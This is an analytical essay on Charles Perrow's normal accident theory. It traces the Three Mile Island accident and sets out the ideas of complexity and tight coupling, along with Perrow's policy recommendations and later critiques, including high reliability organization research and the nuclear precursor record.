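# Charles Perrow's Normal Accident Theory: Complexity, Tight Coupling and Inevitable Failure

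## What happened at Three Mile Island, and why did Perrow call it normal?

Normal accident theory is the claim that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Small failures in such a system combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, developed the theory in response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper on the organizational side of the accident for the President's Commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that no improvement in training, equipment or design could have ruled out such an accident. He turned the argument into a general theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

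Much of the argument depends on what the operators could have known, and when, so the accident is worth following closely.

### How water cools the reactor

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, a type with two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, fission in the core heats the water, which is kept under enough pressure that it doesn't boil. This water then flows to the steam generators, where its heat passes through metal tubes and boils the water in the secondary loop. The resulting steam drives a turbine and condenses, and the feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators. The secondary loop therefore both generates electricity and cools the reactor.

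A tank called the pressurizer connects to the primary loop. It normally holds water with steam above it, and the operators control the pressure of the whole loop by heating or cooling that steam. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

Control rods can stop fission in seconds, but the radioactive fragments it leaves in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 percent of the heat the reactor gave off while running, which is enough to wreck the core if nothing carries it away.

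### The morning of 28 March

The main feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m., while the plant was running close to full power, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying machine. The turbine shut down automatically. Because the secondary loop was no longer removing heat, pressure in the primary loop rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core. Up to this point, the plant had behaved as its designers intended.

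Three emergency feedwater pumps started too, and an operator saw that they were running. But no water reached the steam generators, because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued eight days after the accident, listed this first among six human, design and mechanical failures. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and may not have reopened them, but investigators never established why they were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the problem, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. After eight minutes an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The delay seems to have made little difference to the core, but it distracted a crew that was already overstretched.

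The relief valve mattered far more. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The control panel had a light for this valve, but it showed only whether an electrical signal was going to the valve, not whether the valve was open or shut. The signal had stopped, so the crew thought the valve was shut. According to Perrow, the light had been added as a cheap fix after the valve failed once before at Unit 2, when operators had no easy way to tell its position.

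Two minutes in, with pressure still falling, the high-pressure injection pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. This is the right response when a reactor is losing coolant, but the crew did not know that theirs was. They had no gauge for the water level around the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that nobody had seen a need for one because the vessel was always full in normal running. The crew therefore judged the core's water level by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising.

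The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which is called "going solid". Without the steam cushion, pressure is hard to control, and shocks travelling through the water can break pipes. So about four and a half minutes into the accident, they turned one injection pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later, the pressure had fallen far enough for the water in the reactor to start boiling. The steam pushed water out of the reactor vessel and up into the pressurizer. From then on, the gauge was rising because the vessel was losing the water that covered the core.

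More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but valve leaks had often made it hot in the preceding weeks. Water was collecting in the basement of the reactor building. Detectors outside the reactor vessel gave rising neutron counts because there was less water to block the neutrons, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains. The crew did not know what to make of the counts, which looked as if the chain reaction was picking up.

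Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. Fearing damage to the pumps and pipes, the crew shut off two of them and then, by 5:41, the other two, so nothing was driving water through the core. At 6:22 someone finally closed a backup valve behind the relief valve and stopped the leak, but the crew didn't turn high-pressure injection back up for almost another hour. By then as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core had been above the water, and later calculations put its hottest parts at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The fuel's metal casing reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, some of which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon.

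Part of the core melted. Perrow's 1981 article describes it only as damaged, but he was writing three years before workers lifted the lid off the reactor vessel. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

### Whose error was it?

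Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators. The President's Commission thought that bad design, training and procedures had contributed, but in a passage that Perrow quotes, it named "inappropriate actions by those who were operating the plant" as the major cause. It thought the crew should have known that they were losing coolant. The Essex Corporation, a consulting firm that reported to the NRC, concluded that the errors came from "inadequacies in equipment design, information presentation, emergency procedures and training", and not from any deficiency in the operators.

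The Commission and Essex both accept that cutting the injection was the critical mistake and that the training was poor. But Essex traces the cause further back than the Commission does, from the act itself to what produced it.

Perrow agrees with Essex about blame but is less optimistic about the remedy. If Essex is right, better panels and manuals should solve the problem, and he doubts that they can. A crew has to decide whether to cut the injection before it can know what kind of leak it has, or whether it has one at all. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told its customers to keep the injection running. Perrow reports that several months later those instructions proved dangerous when operators followed them at another plant, and the next version was close to the original. This is probably his best evidence, since it shows that a fix for one accident can create the conditions for another.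 He adds that the record is unfair to operators in general. When they break a procedure and it works, nobody investigates, so people hear only about the departures that ended badly.

*Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course text on the 1984 book, describes how operators under pressure settle on a tentative explanation, find that the first few results fit it, and forget that it was tentative. They then find contrary evidence mysterious when they should treat it as a clue. One supervisor said much the same about Three Mile Island in testimony, "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". The drain pipe temperature may be an example. The crew remembered a reading of about 230°F, but the recorded figure reached 285°F. Perrow suspects that they misread the display because the higher number did not fit their explanation.

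Still, some evidence supports the Commission's view. The plant's procedures told operators to close the backup valve if the drain pipe reached 130°F, and the crew was already used to temperatures above that. Pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which is a textbook sign of lost coolant. An alarm for high water in the basement sounded 11 minutes into the accident. When the crew did close the backup valve, the idea may have come from someone else. By one account, a Babcock & Wilcox representative asked about it over the telephone, and by another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. One operator also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Perrow calls normal accidents "incomprehensible" while they are happening. If a newcomer could see the answer, that word is too strong for at least this part of the accident, and something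 like "very hard to see from the crew's position" would be more accurate.

### The warnings nobody acted on

A similar accident had begun before Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same builder. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and also cut the injection. But the plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and they found the open valve in time to save the core.

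An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate came back worried about what the operators had done, and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superior, Dunn, pushed for the warning too. As Perrow tells it, the memo then moved slowly up through the company to the customer service division, where a manager, Karrasch, said he had passed it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and he answered, in effect, that there was no problem. The colleague wondered which problem he meant. The company still had not sent a warning when the operators at Three Mile Island cut their own injection, eighteen months after Davis-Besse. After the accident, it quickly sent the memo to its customers.

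An engineer named Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering buying a similar reactor, had already worked out much of the accident sequence on paper, including the misleading pressurizer level and the operators' likely response to it. His report reached the NRC in November 1977, but the NRC did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received the report in April 1978, and the company's engineers replied nine months later that they had already considered these matters.

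The President's Commission saw this as a failure of communication. Perrow disagrees, and sides with Karrasch, who told the Commission that the memo had simply been a low priority. Utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the relief valve alone had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Among so many documents, there will always be one that matches the accident that eventually happens, and investigators go back and find it. Perrow concludes that the "warnings" of a normal accident are "socially constructed", meaning that people pick them out from the other reports once they know what happened.

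This reply works well for the 2,000 reports but less well for Dunn's memo, which named the exact mistake and had backers who pressed it for months. The memo stalled partly because of a real technical disagreement, as some of the company's experts feared that leaving the injection on would make the system go solid. If the company had settled that disagreement in 1978, it could have sent the warning that year. Perrow's second reply is narrower but seems better to me. He argues that the memo would have helped only a crew that knew it was losing coolant, and this crew did not know.

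### What "normal" means

At a press conference two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox said that one valve had failed and that the operators had not used the plant's planned response. Perrow calls this kind of event a "discrete" accident, and notes that owners like the category because the problem can be fixed without giving up the system. He later called this type a component failure accident, in which a part, a procedure or a person fails and the consequences follow a foreseeable path. In *Normal Accidents*, he gives the example of a dam failure, which may be impossible to stop but which anyone can understand because "a component simply failed".

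A system accident, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, involves several failures that interact in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, distinguishes system accidents from component failure accidents only by whether the system's designers had anticipated the interaction. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, so a dam failure that floods a town can be a component failure accident, while a system accident can happen without hurting anyone.

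Three Mile Island shows a weakness in Perrow's criterion that the interaction of failures be unanticipated. Michelson and Dunn had each anticipated much of the interaction, so whether the accident meets the criterion depends on whose foresight counts. Critics who hold that the accident was preventable start from this point.

Perrow calls these accidents normal because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, as mortality is in people. *Book Review Normal Accidents* quotes his comparison, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He does not mean that such accidents happen often or that anyone should accept them. The 1981 article is a little looser, calling normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and forecasting how many more to expect.

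That article gives a normal accident four features:

- Signals that look like warnings only in retrospect.
- Several failures of design and equipment, which are unavoidable because nothing is perfect.
- Some operator error, which often does not count as error until people understand the logic of the accident.
- "Negative synergy", where the failures together do far more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

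The first three turn up in all sorts of accidents, so Perrow's argument depends mostly on the fourth. He attributes it to systems whose parts are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", a phrase that combines two properties his 1984 book separates. A plant could have either one without the other. Water from a purifying machine getting into air lines and stopping the feedwater pumps is an example of interaction, because two parts affected each other along a path that nobody had planned. The steam generators are an example of tight coupling, because they can boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with the 15 or 30 minutes Perrow gives for other firms' designs, which leaves the crew very little time.

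## Which systems does the theory say must fail, and what did Perrow want done about them?

Perrow's 1984 book sorts systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, which lets a failure spread before people can contain it. Perrow argues that systems with a good deal of both are the ones prone to system accidents.

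### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow sets eight traits of complex systems against their linear opposites:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts sit far apart |
| One component serves several others ("common-mode connections") | Each connection has its own purpose |
| Subsystems connect with one another | Subsystems stand alone |
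| Few substitutes | Easy substitution |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls, which affect one another | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Operators infer what is happening from indirect readings | Operators have direct readings |
| People only partly understand the process | People understand the process well |

Sometimes two parts become linked just because they are close together. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of excerpts from the book's second edition, includes the case of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, although nobody had designed a path there from the tank. It then evaporated into an explosive gas, which ignited.

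Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, a blog review of the book, quotes a similar case from an airliner over Iowa. A bundle of wires chafed where it passed behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the machine, and the extra current burned the insulation off several others. A circuit breaker failed to trip, the warning lights did not come on, and the crew had to land an overweight plane at night without landing flaps or reverse thrust.

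Designers also create links on purpose, usually for efficiency. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. But if the heat exchanger fails, both stages go wrong together, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together, as *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains.

Perrow distinguishes complexity from sophistication. He calls the production of fighter planes linear, though it is "anything but simple", and he calls universities complex. He also doesn't count visible interactions as complex, even when they fall outside the normal sequence. If a crane is about to drop its load on a boiler, for example, the operator knows exactly what will happen next.

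In the book, a tightly coupled system has four main traits. Its processes cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. When a loosely coupled system fails, people can often improvise a recovery, but in a tightly coupled one they depend mostly on backups and substitutes that the designers provided. Some improvisation is still possible. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core, and although one soon failed, the other ran for days.

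A shortage of substitutes appears in both of Perrow's lists, so the two dimensions overlap a little.

### The chart

Perrow puts the two dimensions on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. These are some of the systems he places on it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
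| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

A nuclear plant is complex because its parts affect one another in hidden ways and its operators rely on indirect readings. It is also tightly coupled, because the fuel keeps producing decay heat whether or not the operators understand the problem.

A dam is just as tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest. But its interactions are linear, so Perrow uses dam failure as his example of a component failure accident.

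A university is complex because a decision in one part can have odd effects in another. It is also loosely coupled, so these effects rarely do much damage. Another teacher can take over a class, a dean can withdraw a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order. Perrow adds that universities value unexpected interactions.

On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor of public policy, points out in his review *Beyond Body Counts* (1984) that there is also time to switch the line off before a safety problem spreads. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, however, uses the assembly line as an example of tight coupling, because workers must respond quickly to a breakdown or the line will turn out a long run of defective products. Both descriptions are reasonable, which suggests that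 the placements depend heavily on judgment.

Perrow warns against treating the four cells as strict categories. Strictly speaking, "linear" and "complex" describe interactions rather than whole systems, and linear interactions predominate in every system. *Book Review Normal Accidents* estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in a vulnerable system and 99 percent in a safer one, which means the vulnerable system has ten times the share of complex interactions.

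Systems can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, and Perrow considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He thinks most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled later become less so.

### Why accidents are inevitable

The argument for inevitability has four premises:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
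2. Failures can combine in more ways than anyone can foresee.
3. Safeguards cover only the cases that designers foresaw, and they add complexity of their own.
4. Tight coupling removes the time that people would need to understand a surprise and recover from it.

If all four hold, then sooner or later some combination of failures will get past the safeguards and spread.

Accidents are hard to foresee because parts can fail in combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Fifty parts can fail in 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 different groups of three. Staff at Three Mile Island put the number of valves in the plant at one or two thousand, and a thousand valves alone make almost half a million pairs. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers cannot check them all to find the ones that aren't. In 1981, Perrow reported that the nuclear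 industry trained operators only for accidents that the design had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. It did not simulate accidents with several causes, because the possibilities were nearly limitless.

The usual defence is redundancy, meaning duplicate parts or checks that work when the first one fails. Suppose a plant has two backups and each fails 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. But suppose a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire or a badly written maintenance procedure. That cause disables both once in 1,000 times, so they fail together about eleven times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. A third identical backup would barely help if the same cause disabled it too.

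This is a common-mode failure, where one cause disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. Even so, the second backup in this example is worth having, because it cuts the chance of losing all protection from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900. Redundancy can help less than designers expect, but this example isn't evidence that it makes a system more dangerous.

That stronger claim depends on the complexity that safeguards add. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on added complexity and complained that every proposed fix was for "more components and more complexity". One safeguard, a valve that stops liquid flowing backwards between two tanks, may let liquid through in the normal direction for years, then jam when the flow reverses. Kelman notes that safety devices need testing and maintenance like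 any other equipment, but are often the first to be neglected when staff are short, since the plant can run without them. On a larger scale, the test of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to Princeton University Press's description of the second edition.

These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but the four premises don't establish whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent.

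### How much "inevitable" means

A serious accident becomes nearly certain given enough time if its chance each year stays the same and is above zero. If the chance is *p* in every reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and each reactor-year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident in *n* reactor-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 400 reactors run for ten years and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident is 98 percent. If the annual risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 4 percent, and the reactors would have to run for about a thousand years before it reached 98 percent. An accident is "inevitable" at both rates, but a society might reasonably accept the lower rate and refuse the higher one. The case for giving up a technology therefore has to rest on how often accidents happen and how much harm they do.

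In 1981, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years. Because this rate includes near accidents, it is little help in estimating how often a reactor will contaminate a city.

His better argument was that nobody had enough experience with large reactors to know how safe they were. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had accumulated about 500 reactor-years of operation, but fewer than 35 of those came from plants that large. Even a perfect record over 35 reactor-years would have been weak evidence of safety. If the risk of an accident were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 97 percent chance of seeing none in that time. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be more than 99.9 percent, so a clean record would hardly help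 anyone tell the two risks apart.

According to a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, the NRC put the chance of a U.S. nuclear accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 percent or more. With about 100 reactors running for 20 years, a 50 percent chance works out to roughly 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year.

Most system accidents are also far from catastrophic. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, Perrow estimated that about 10 percent of the roughly 3,000 event reports that nuclear plants filed each year described accidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, almost none of which hurt anyone.

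In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains why even a large failure may do little harm. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. None was, because a disaster on that scale requires a large amount of poison, the right wind, and people nearby who have no warning.

Kelman saw this gap when the book came out. He asked how far experience would make interactions less surprising, and how far engineers could separate the reactor core from the parts of a plant where things go wrong. He said he could not answer these questions and doubted that Perrow could. The objection is fair, because the four premises describe only how an accident can happen, and the answers would help determine how often accidents do happen.

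### Central control or local judgment

Perrow argues that the people who run a complex, tightly coupled system face conflicting demands, which limits how much better management can help.

Tight coupling requires central control. Events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so everyone else needs to follow set procedures without stopping to argue. Complexity requires giving front-line operators the freedom to act on their own judgment, because they have the best chance of working out what is going on when small failures interact in a way that no procedure covers.

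This conflict does not arise in the other three cells of the chart. A dam can run on central control because its failures are familiar, and a university can leave decisions to its departments because mistakes spread slowly. An assembly line could use either arrangement.

The conflict arose with the injection pumps at Three Mile Island. The operators cut the flow because they had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill with water, so in one sense they were too obedient. But this also overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly, so they arguably had too much freedom as well. A stricter rule would have helped only if it had been the right one for that accident.

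Perrow found that risky systems were generally too centralized, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers. But he accepted that quick, centralized responses had advantages, and he saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. *Book Review Normal Accidents* concludes from this that all nuclear plants will be "badly run" in one way or another. That goes further than the argument supports, because an organization that cannot fully have both centralized and decentralized control may still have enough of each to be acceptably safe.

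### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow did not expect better management to remove the danger, so he asked which systems were worth keeping. In the book's last chapter, he weighs each system's catastrophic potential against the cost of its alternatives. His measure of catastrophic potential includes component failure accidents as well as system accidents, so his advice doesn't depend entirely on normal accident theory.

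It also depends on who gets hurt. The Columbia review quotes his four classes of victim:

- First-party victims operate the system.
- Second-party victims are other staff, or users such as a ship's passengers.
- Third-party victims are innocent bystanders.
- Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations.

Perrow argues that the number of people at risk generally rises from each class to the next, while they get less compensation and know less about the danger. For the final ranking he ignored operators altogether and counted more than 100 deaths among passengers as a catastrophe. He reached three verdicts, which *Book Review Normal Accidents* summarizes:

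- **Abandon** systems with high catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives. He puts nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- **Restrict** systems that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace. These include some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.
- **Tolerate and improve** the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

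Chemical plants are in the same cell of the first chart as nuclear plants, but Perrow would keep them, so he did not condemn systems just for being complex and tightly coupled. He thought a chemical accident would normally kill hundreds of bystanders, while the worst nuclear accidents could kill thousands or millions. Bhopal happened months after the book appeared, and Perrow later put its death toll at between 4,000 and 10,000. One accident does not refute a claim about what normally happens, but it shows how uncertain the harm estimates behind his recommendations were.

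One option for the systems that society keeps is to accept that accidents will happen and limit the damage. The DuPont gunpowder mills in nineteenth-century Delaware had thick stone walls on three sides and a flimsy one facing the river, so explosions blew out over the water. Perrow admits that this is hard to copy in a huge modern plant near a city. In 1981 he suggested letting rivers flood thinly settled land instead of building huge dams above towns, and requiring propane trucks to carry enough insurance to pay for the buildings they might blow up.

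Perrow opposed nuclear power because reactors are complex and tightly coupled, and because the people they endanger are mostly bystanders and future generations. He mentioned 100,000 immediate deaths as a possible toll. He also thought the United States could manage without nuclear power. In 1981 nuclear plants supplied about 12 percent of the country's electricity, and he said other power stations had more than twice that much spare capacity, before counting conservation or solar power.

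Perrow accepted that engineers could design safer reactors. American plants were scaled-up versions of naval reactors, and he cites reports that Canadian designs were more forgiving, though less efficient. But every design has to remove decay heat for days after shutdown, which limits how loose the coupling can get. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) still wanted to abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could divide them into modules, separate units that keep a failure from spreading. That objection would be weaker against a new design with such units.

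Perrow's case against nuclear weapons rests more on the scale of the harm than on the likelihood of an accident. According to Collins, Perrow suggested that these systems were so prone to failure that too few parts would work at the same time to cause a catastrophe by accident. His case also depends on countries losing little by giving the weapons up, which anyone who believes that they deter war would deny.

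Reviewers were unconvinced by Perrow's economic analysis. He called his own weighing of costs "impressionistic", and the Columbia review described his discussion of economic consequences as "vague and superficial". He wrote, for instance, that the disruption from abandoning nuclear power would be "serious" but might be better than contaminating a populated area. That comparison leaves out how likely contamination is. Kelman, who knew the field of risk assessment, found Perrow's treatment of it "oversimplified if at times insightful".

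The Columbia review's most damaging criticism is that Perrow left out people harmed by "run of the mill pollution" because his subject was accidents. That omission makes sense in a theory of accidents but not in a comparison of energy sources. Much of the spare generating capacity he wanted to use in 1981 would have burned coal, oil or gas, which harms people even when nothing goes wrong. If that harm is large enough, counting it against the alternatives to nuclear power could change his verdict.

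Many governments are now moving toward nuclear power instead. In May 2025, President Trump signed executive orders aimed at quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law. Taiwan, however, shut its last working reactor the same month. Constellation Energy announced in September 2024 that it would restart Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the undamaged reactor that had closed in 2019 for economic reasons, and sell the power to Microsoft.

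## Do the accident record and the critics bear the theory out?

Perrow's 1981 forecast is the easiest part of his case to check. He predicted about sixteen further serious accidents or near accidents in 400 reactor-years, or roughly five years of American operation. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, so if "serious" means a meltdown, the correct number was zero. But Perrow also counted near accidents, and he never said how close to an accident an event had to come to qualify.

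The NRC's records allow a rough answer. NRC (1999) describes a precursor as an event that would have left the core without enough cooling if further failures had followed. Analysts calculate the chance that each precursor would have led to core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives totals for 1969 to 2005. American reactors ran for roughly 3,000 reactor-years in that time, and the last column scales the totals down to the 400 reactor-years in Perrow's forecast.

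| Chance of core damage, given the event | Events, 1969–2005 | Average per 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 166 | 22 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 3.5 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.4 |

A count of sixteen near accidents is about right if the term covers any event with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging the core, but it is more than four times too high if the threshold is 1 in 1,000.

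These averages probably make the early 1980s look safer than they were, because the industry was improving. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* identified 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, three times as many as Perrow had counted. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, reported five precursors in 1997, the fewest since 1970. The NRC found only two in 2019. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reported that potential precursors rose in 2024 but remained close to the historical low.

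Most American reactors still have designs from the 1960s and 1970s, so this decline suggests that experience and better management can do more than Perrow allowed. But analysts calculate the chance of core damage by tracing an event through sequences of failures already in their models, so their estimates would leave out a normal accident, which is one that nobody had thought of.

### Perrow's verdict on the famous disasters

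The record is worse outside the United States. In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and in 2012 he pointed out that the next three decades had brought two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But in the same essay he denied that either was a normal accident, so they support his fear of nuclear power but not his explanation of how it would go wrong.

He had already said the same about other disasters. In *Accidents, Normal*, he considered Bhopal, Chernobyl, the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger after its launch in 1986, and the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989. He concluded that none was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and all four accidents were "clearly avoidable".

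Perrow took longer to reach a view on Fukushima, where an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami then flooded it. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, written three weeks after the accident, Perrow (2011) focused on known dangers that people had ignored. Engineers had planned for waves of up to 10.5 feet and relied on a 13-foot cliff, but the wave was between 30 and 46 feet high. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement. A member of the Japanese parliament had raised the tsunami risk with Tepco, the plant's owner, at least 20 times in 2003. Perrow did see a common-mode failure in the site's layout, since six reactors in one place could all lose power together, but his example of a normal accident was Three Mile Island.

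That November, in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow called the disaster "commonplace" and even "prosaic". In the abstract, though, he linked Fukushima to the "normal" accidents that complex, tightly coupled systems will inevitably have. He dropped that reading in his 2012 essay. Tepco had by then admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings, and Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling had "aided" the accident but had not caused it.

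By this time he was also using a narrower definition. In the 2012 essay, a normal accident is one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures still interact and cascade. His original definition depends only on whether designers and operators had anticipated the interaction. The newer definition would exclude an accident that nobody could have foreseen if the company was careless. It also makes the theory harder to test on real disasters, because an investigator can nearly always find somebody who did not try hard enough.

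Perrow also thought a technology shouldn't be judged by its disasters alone, because so much depends on luck. The 17 American chemical releases that could have been as deadly as Bhopal show this, and he gives other examples. An explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 wrecked a chemical plant and part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, when few people were at work and most of the townspeople were out shopping. In Florida, a cloud of explosive vapor large enough to destroy a suburb formed at night, when there was no traffic to provide a spark. After Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar leak. Less gas escaped and it was less toxic, and hospitals treated about 100 people. Government inspectors had recently declared the plant very safe, but after the leak they called it an accident waiting to happen.

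So a short list of catastrophes understates how often dangerous systems fail badly. It doesn't follow that the failures were system accidents.

### Organizations that seldom fail

If bad management caused the famous disasters, good management may be able to prevent similar ones. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organizations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, which they called high reliability organizations. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini set out the argument in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*.

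*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes what the group observed on aircraft carriers, where at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that catches a landing plane and a senior officer oversaw them. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck could call off a landing. The paper also reports that in the organizations La Porte and Consolini studied, which also included American air traffic control, people knew almost everything technical about their work and still worried that they had missed something. Their leaders agreed that safety mattered as much as performance.

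From this, the researchers inferred that an organization can avoid system accidents if it has the right habits. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog essay *High reliability organizations*, writes that they don't assume people behave rationally, only that well-designed organizations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". The carriers also seem to avoid Perrow's dilemma about central control, because they keep a strict chain of command but let whoever is closest to the problem decide in an emergency.

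The observations are valuable, but they don't establish that much. The researchers chose these organizations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the habits produced the records or whether organizations with bad records had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the carriers were on peacetime exercises, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. A sailor who waves off a landing doesn't need to understand the whole ship, because the plane can nearly always fly around safely and try again. That may not be true at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing and come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway.

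Perrow replied that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled, so its good record did not count against his theory. Leveson and her colleagues agree, noting that controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. They add that aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, since they have several ways to delay or divert a plane. If they are right, the Berkeley group had found safe organizations, but not ones that stayed safe despite the combination of complexity and tight coupling that worried Perrow.

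However, if this reply treats a good safety record as a sign of loose coupling, no safe organization could count against the theory. Perrow acknowledges this problem in a footnote to his chart, which Leveson and her colleagues quote. He admits that he may have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents, gives air traffic control as an example, and says there is no way to avoid "this possible circularity". As a remedy, he proposed using stricter concepts and testing the scheme on systems that he had not used to build it.

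Sagan came closer to a real test in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which applied both theories to the same accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons program. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the system wrongly, so the alarm sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. A car had to race out to stop them before they took off.

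The weapons program should have supported the high reliability view, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had strong reasons to put safety first. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan still found that view inadequate. He thought competing groups inside the military had made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents, and that some of the lessons they drew made matters worse.

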